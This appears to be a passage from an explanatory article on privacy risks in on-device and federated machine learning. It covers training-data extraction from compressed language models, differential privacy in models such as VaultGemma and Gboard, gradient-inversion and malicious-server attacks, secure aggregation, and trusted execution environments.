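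In their simplified model of fine-tuning, quadrupling the number of photos per category halves g. For the unusual mole, this would lower the chance from 14% to 1.8%. Their experiments confirmed the general pattern, but adding photos protected the most exposed ones less. On a set of medical images, halving the attacker's average advantage over guessing took about four times as many images per category, while halving it for the most exposed image took about 13 times as many.

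In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) tried to extract training data from language models small enough for many phones, though they had office computers in mind. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 real business emails mixed with 100 invented ones. Each invented email contained a random reference number and appeared between 3 and 100 times. They then gave each model the beginning of each invented email and checked whether it produced the right number.

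They also compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, which means rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Q4_K_M, a common format, considers only the weights when rounding. AWQ first runs sample text through the model and rounds more carefully where that text produces the strongest activations. The table shows the percentage of reference numbers extracted:

| Model | Uncompressed | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
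|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 30.3% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.6% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 30.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

A single wrong token makes a reference number wrong. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, AWQ changed the most likely next token at 78% of the positions where a memorised number should begin, compared with 48% for Q4_K_M. Both changed it at less than 1% of positions in the emails' standard wording, where one token had nearly all the probability.

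These results don't show that compression is a reliable defence. The attacker in the study could only send prompts, and the two largest models were tested once each. AWQ also left traces of membership. The compressed 1-billion-weight model gave the invented emails lower probabilities than real emails it had never been trained on, so an attacker who looked for unusually *low* probabilities would achieve an AUC of 0.78. Kapelinski and Kreutz found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they used only one shadow model.

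The fine-tuning method also affects how much training data can be extracted from a model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that it greatly reduces memorisation compared with training all the weights. In their tests, Kapelinski and Kreutz still extracted 23 to 28% of the numbers from uncompressed LoRA models, but none from those compressed to either 4-bit format. When they made the training steps ten times larger, they could again extract numbers from the compressed 3-billion-weight model, 25% with Q4_K_M and 7% with AWQ.

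Attackers can still detect whether a record was in the training data when a model is fine-tuned with LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, instead of with shadow models, and reaches an AUC of 0.775. Anyone who extracts the skin company's weights could make the same comparison.

### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training. This doesn't protect a record that appears only once, and a search for exact copies can miss near-duplicates, such as several photos of the same mole.

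An output filter checks a model's answers for training text or personal details before the user receives them. It can stop exact copies but may miss a reworded record. A model stolen from a server or extracted from an app runs without the filter. A filter that looks for exact matches also needs a list to compare answers with, and storing that list on the phone could expose the data it is meant to protect.

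### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible models S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means that the record makes less difference. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails. The formula also limits membership inference:

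true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of the training set's members. This limit is e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit at the same false-positive rate is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

The guarantee holds against any attack, including attacks on the weights, so unlike a filter, it still applies after someone extracts the model from a phone.

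The usual way to achieve this is to change how training uses gradients. For each record, the software calculates a gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a maximum length C. It adds up the gradients of a large batch of records, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to adjust the weights. Patterns that many records share survive the noise, while the effect of a single record is hard to distinguish from it.

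Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion weights from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of text. The researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with showed some.

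The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For text in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records guarantees only an ε of 14, which is too weak to be useful.

The model is also much less accurate than an ordinary one of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
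|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, which accounts for some of the gap. *VaultGemma* compares the private model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

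The skin company could avoid some of this loss of accuracy by starting from an ordinary public model and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This would protect the hospital's patients but not the people in the public model's training data. Tobaben and colleagues write that the loss is often negligible with a good starting model and tens of thousands of examples per category.

Without differential privacy, even a large dataset gives limited protection against attacks that identify training images. Tobaben and colleagues estimate that an ordinary fine-tuned classifier with two categories needs about 19,000 images in each to keep an attack's average true-positive rate within the limit guaranteed by differential privacy at ε = 1. That estimate assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Protecting the most exposed image to the same standard would take about 7 million, even at a false-positive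 rate of 10%. A hospital with a few hundred melanoma photos has far too few to rely on dataset size alone, and the noise added for differential privacy would also reduce accuracy most on a dataset that small.

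## What phones reveal when they help train a model

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals, but someone still has to gather the training records in one place. Federated learning avoids this by leaving the records on people's phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, has used this method for years. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes Gboard as one of the company's earliest adopters of federated learning.

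### One round of training

Suppose the skin company wants to improve its classifier with patients' own photos, which a doctor has since diagnosed. One round of federated learning has four steps:

1. The server chooses a group of phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own photos, in one step or several.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which is either a gradient or the total change in the weights.
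4. The server averages the updates from all U phones and adds the result to the weights:

W_new = W + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_U) / U

Each training round starts from the weights the previous round produced. Gboard trains only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, federated learning is on by default, but users can turn it off.

Every participant receives the current weights, so a competitor who joins with an ordinary phone gets white-box access to the model. A phone that takes part in two successive rounds can also subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the average update. The server's operator can see each phone's update separately unless the updates are hidden. Dang and colleagues note that in sensor networks, a nearby gateway may combine the updates first, which gives its operator the same view.

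### Reading an input from an update

The photos themselves stay on the phones, but an update can contain enough information to reconstruct them. The simplest case is a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes with z. The gradient for each weight is g times the corresponding input, and the gradient for the bias is g. Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives that weight's input.

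Suppose a mole is 6 millimetres wide and has grown by 2 millimetres. With weights of 0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0, the model gives a score, z, of 5. If the correct score is 8 and the error is ½(z − 8)², then the gradient of the error with respect to the score, g, is −3. The phone sends weight gradients of −18 and −6 and a bias gradient of −3. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the mole's width and growth, 6 and 2 millimetres.

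If the phone trains on two moles at once, their gradients mix. Suppose the second mole is 4 millimetres wide, has grown by 1, and has a g of −1. The combined gradients are −22, −7 and −4, and division gives 5.5 and 1.75, which match neither mole. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that division gives an exact result only if a single record activates that part of the layer. Division recovers the original input only if the linear layer comes first in the model.

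Language models also leak words through the embedding table. Training changes only the table's rows for tokens in the text, so the non-zero rows of its gradient reveal which words a user typed, though not their order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy remedy, which is not to train the embedding table.

### Gradient matching

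For deeper networks, the server can search for an input that would have produced the update. It starts with a random image x, calculates the gradient that this image would cause, and adjusts the pixels to reduce

D(∇L(x, y), G) + λR(x)

Here G is the gradient the phone sent, y is the photo's label and D measures how much the two gradients differ. R penalises unnatural images, such as those with large jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The server can often work out the label from the update beforehand.

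Zhu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019, using small, shallow networks. Many later demonstrations also used conditions that made the attack easier. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that most attacks had been tested only at the start of training, when the weights were still random, and that the threat is mostly limited to the first few passes through the data. Researchers attacking text commonly assumed that the attacker knew the length of every sentence and that the phone had turned off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training.

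### Recovering photos under realistic conditions

Guo and colleagues found that larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and better-trained models all made reconstruction less accurate. The attack reconstructed a single image from ResNet-50 less accurately than a batch of 64 images from the smaller ResNet-18.

A phone also reveals less if it takes several training steps before sending an update, because the server sees only the total change. Guo and colleagues tested this on 32-pixel images, scoring the server's reconstructions by their similarity to the originals, with 1 for a perfect copy. A server that ignored the extra steps scored between 0.13 and 0.23. One that knew the phone's training settings and simulated the steps scored between 0.30 and 0.53. They conclude that this kind of training resists gradient matching on its own, but the company running the server normally chooses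 the training settings, so the higher scores are the relevant ones.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tests image models fine-tuned with LoRA. Each phone has 16 private images and takes two to eight training steps before sending its update. An attack that uses an image generator worked better when phones took more steps. These images were also only 32-pixel pictures, and in Guo and colleagues' tests, attacks on LoRA updates worked on small images but failed on large ones.

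Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker a single photo per update and its label, with no dropout. They tested five modern image models on 224-pixel photos. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, while reconstructions from the others showed noise or faint colours. Small design choices could determine whether a model leaked images, as one version of ResNet-18 did and another with the same layers in a different order did not.

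Several members of this team work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, but they strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed. A more important limitation is that they excluded attackers with an image generator trained on similar data. The skin company could train one on its hospital photos.

The results for photos may not apply to tables of patient records. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might let someone reconstruct sensitive information, and the providers did not extend the project.

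### Recovering text

Attacks on text have remained more effective under realistic conditions than attacks on photos. An attacker can check guesses against a fixed vocabulary, which photos don't have. Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, recovered up to 92.9% of the training text in the standard test settings. It estimates which parts of the model were disabled by dropout, then rearranges the recovered tokens into sentences. With dropout on and the embedding table frozen, it recovered up to 48.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It also remained effective with batches of up to 128 texts.

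Phones that fine-tune a language model would probably train only a small set of added weights, such as LoRA's, which gives the server less information. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains how this limits an earlier attack called DAGER. Each column of a layer's gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the text. If there are at least as many columns as tokens, the attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary has an embedding that fits the mixtures. LoRA usually leaves between 1 and 64 columns, so the attack fails on a batch with more tokens than columns.

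*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works despite the small number of trained weights. It targets a different design, which places one of the added modules directly after the embedding table. The attack uses that module's gradient to list the words in the batch, then assembles sentences from the list, using grammar and the gradients of later modules to reject wrong combinations. The reconstructions scored above 99 out of 100 on matching words and word pairs, even with 128 texts per batch. The server only had to read the updates it normally receives. The test texts were mostly short, such as sentences from film reviews, and the attack doesn't directly apply to other fine-tuning designs.

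### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can send out a model designed to leak training data. In an attack called Robbing the Fed, the server adds a linear layer at the start of the model. All the layer's neurons measure the same property, such as brightness, but each has a different cutoff. For example, one neuron might respond to photos brighter than 40 and the next to photos brighter than 50. If a batch contains photos with brightnesses of 45 and 70, the first neuron's gradient mixes both photos, while the second's contains only the brighter one. Subtracting the second gradient from the first isolates the darker photo, which the server can recover by division. With 1,000 neurons, Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 photos from a batch of 64 on each dataset they tested.

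Other attacks change only the model's weights, not its structure. One, called Fishing, makes the model less confident about a chosen category, so that a photo from that category produces a much larger gradient than the rest of the batch. The server can then apply gradient matching as if the phone had trained on that photo alone.

MineGrad, an attack by Sami and colleagues, extends this approach to LoRA. The server alters the public part of the model once and the LoRA weights in every round. The altered model marks each position in the text with large values, so each column of a LoRA gradient mostly contains the token from one position. One layer can reveal only as many tokens as it has columns, so the attack uses several layers. It recovered text and images accurately.

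Guo and colleagues consider attacks that use altered models impractical because phones can detect such models. Sami and colleagues reply that people commonly download models without any formal check, and that training usually runs at night, when nobody is watching. The company that runs the server usually also writes the app, so a check inside the app would not protect users from that company unless outsiders could inspect it.

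### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them individually. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example, phones A and B share the number 20, A and C share 35, and B and C share 11:

| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
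| A | 4 | +20 + 35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20 + 11 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −35 − 11 | −45 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Real systems use remainders, as in secret sharing, so that the size of a masked number reveals nothing.

If phone C loses its connection before sending, the server gets 57, 46 of which comes from masks that no longer cancel. The other phones then have to help remove those masks. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that secure aggregation has seen limited use because phones must stay online for several exchanges. Google's newer protocol needs only one message from most phones, while small committees of phones help unlock the total. Google announced the protocol in May 2026 for measuring how well Android's safety features work, not for training Gboard.

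The sum protects a phone only if the other participants are real. If the server secretly controls B and C, it can subtract their updates and read A's. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists such fake participants as a weakness of these protocols. An attack called LOKI works without them. The server sends each phone a differently altered model, so that each phone's data ends up in a separate part of the sum. Secure aggregation also prevents an honest server from checking individual updates for sabotage.

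### Adding noise to updates

Differential privacy can hide one person's contribution even from someone who sees the sum. In federated learning, the system applies the length limit and noise from the previous section to each phone's whole update, so the guarantee can cover everything a person contributed, not just one record.

The result is much noisier if the phones add the noise than if the server does. If each of n phones adds noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√n. If the server adds the same amount once, the standard deviation is only σ. With 6,500 phones, the first method leaves about 81 times as much noise. But if the server adds the noise, users have to trust its operator not to look at the updates first.

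Gboard's server adds the noise. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported that more than 30 Gboard models had guarantees with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Only two of the models, for English in the US and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. For the others, the noise protected users from people who examined the finished model, but not from Google.

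The strongest privacy guarantees came from very large groups of phones. Training the model for Brazilian Portuguese used more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone could take part more than twice. A less common language may not have enough users for this.

### Letting phones check the server

Server TEEs can reduce the need to trust the company. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google used them to find new words for Gboard's dictionary. The phone encrypts the words and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows. A program called a ledger, which runs in a TEE, holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those steps, which must also run in a TEE. As with Apple's servers, the phone first checks an attestation and a public log, which here also covers the list of steps. The ledger also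 stops Google from repeating the same analysis, because repetition could average out the noise.

The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. It guaranteed ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per phone per week. The older method, in which phones added the noise themselves, guaranteed only ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. But the new method uploads the words, so their secrecy depends on the TEE.

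Google has since used TEEs to train a Gboard model. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports on an English model that took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a test on some of Gboard's users, it did as well as the existing model on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Its privacy cost fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on another scale, ρ, which converts to ε as follows:

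ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With the δ of 10⁻¹⁰ that Google uses elsewhere, this gives at most 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. The limit on membership inference from the previous section shows what these numbers mean for users:

| Gboard model | ε | Most participants an attack could identify at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | 0.994 | 0.27% |
| Spanish, Spain (2024) | 3.42 | 3.1% |
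| Weakest guarantee reported in 2024 | 13.69 | No limit |
| English, before TEEs | At most 8.3 | No limit |
| English, with TEEs (2026) | At most 4.7 | 11% |

These are worst-case limits. Xu and Zhang note that tests of such models suggest they leak less in practice.

Google's own researchers found side channels in the TEE system that an insider could use to get around the differential privacy (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*). They showed how added noise can reduce two of them, and had already put one of these fixes into the public code. The attacks on memory modules described earlier also defeated AMD's TEE, which the word-discovery system runs on. Gascón and Raykova's design therefore uses secure aggregation inside the TEE, so that someone who breaks into it still finds no individual phone's data.

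### Training data kept on the phone

Nearly all of this research concerns what the server can learn. Huang and colleagues write in their July 2026 survey that work on the security of AI in phone apps has dealt only with models that are no longer being trained, and that the risks of training on the phone remain unexplored. During training, the phone's memory holds the user's data, the gradients and the updates before any mask or noise protects them. Other software that gets past the phone's isolation could read them.

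Training can also mean that the phone keeps data it would otherwise delete. The skin app could delete a photo after showing the result, but to train on the photo later, it has to store it until the phone is charging and idle, and possibly until a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis. When Gboard's setting for improving voice recognition for everyone is on, the phone stores audio recordings and transcripts of what the user says. Users can delete them in the keyboard's privacy settings.
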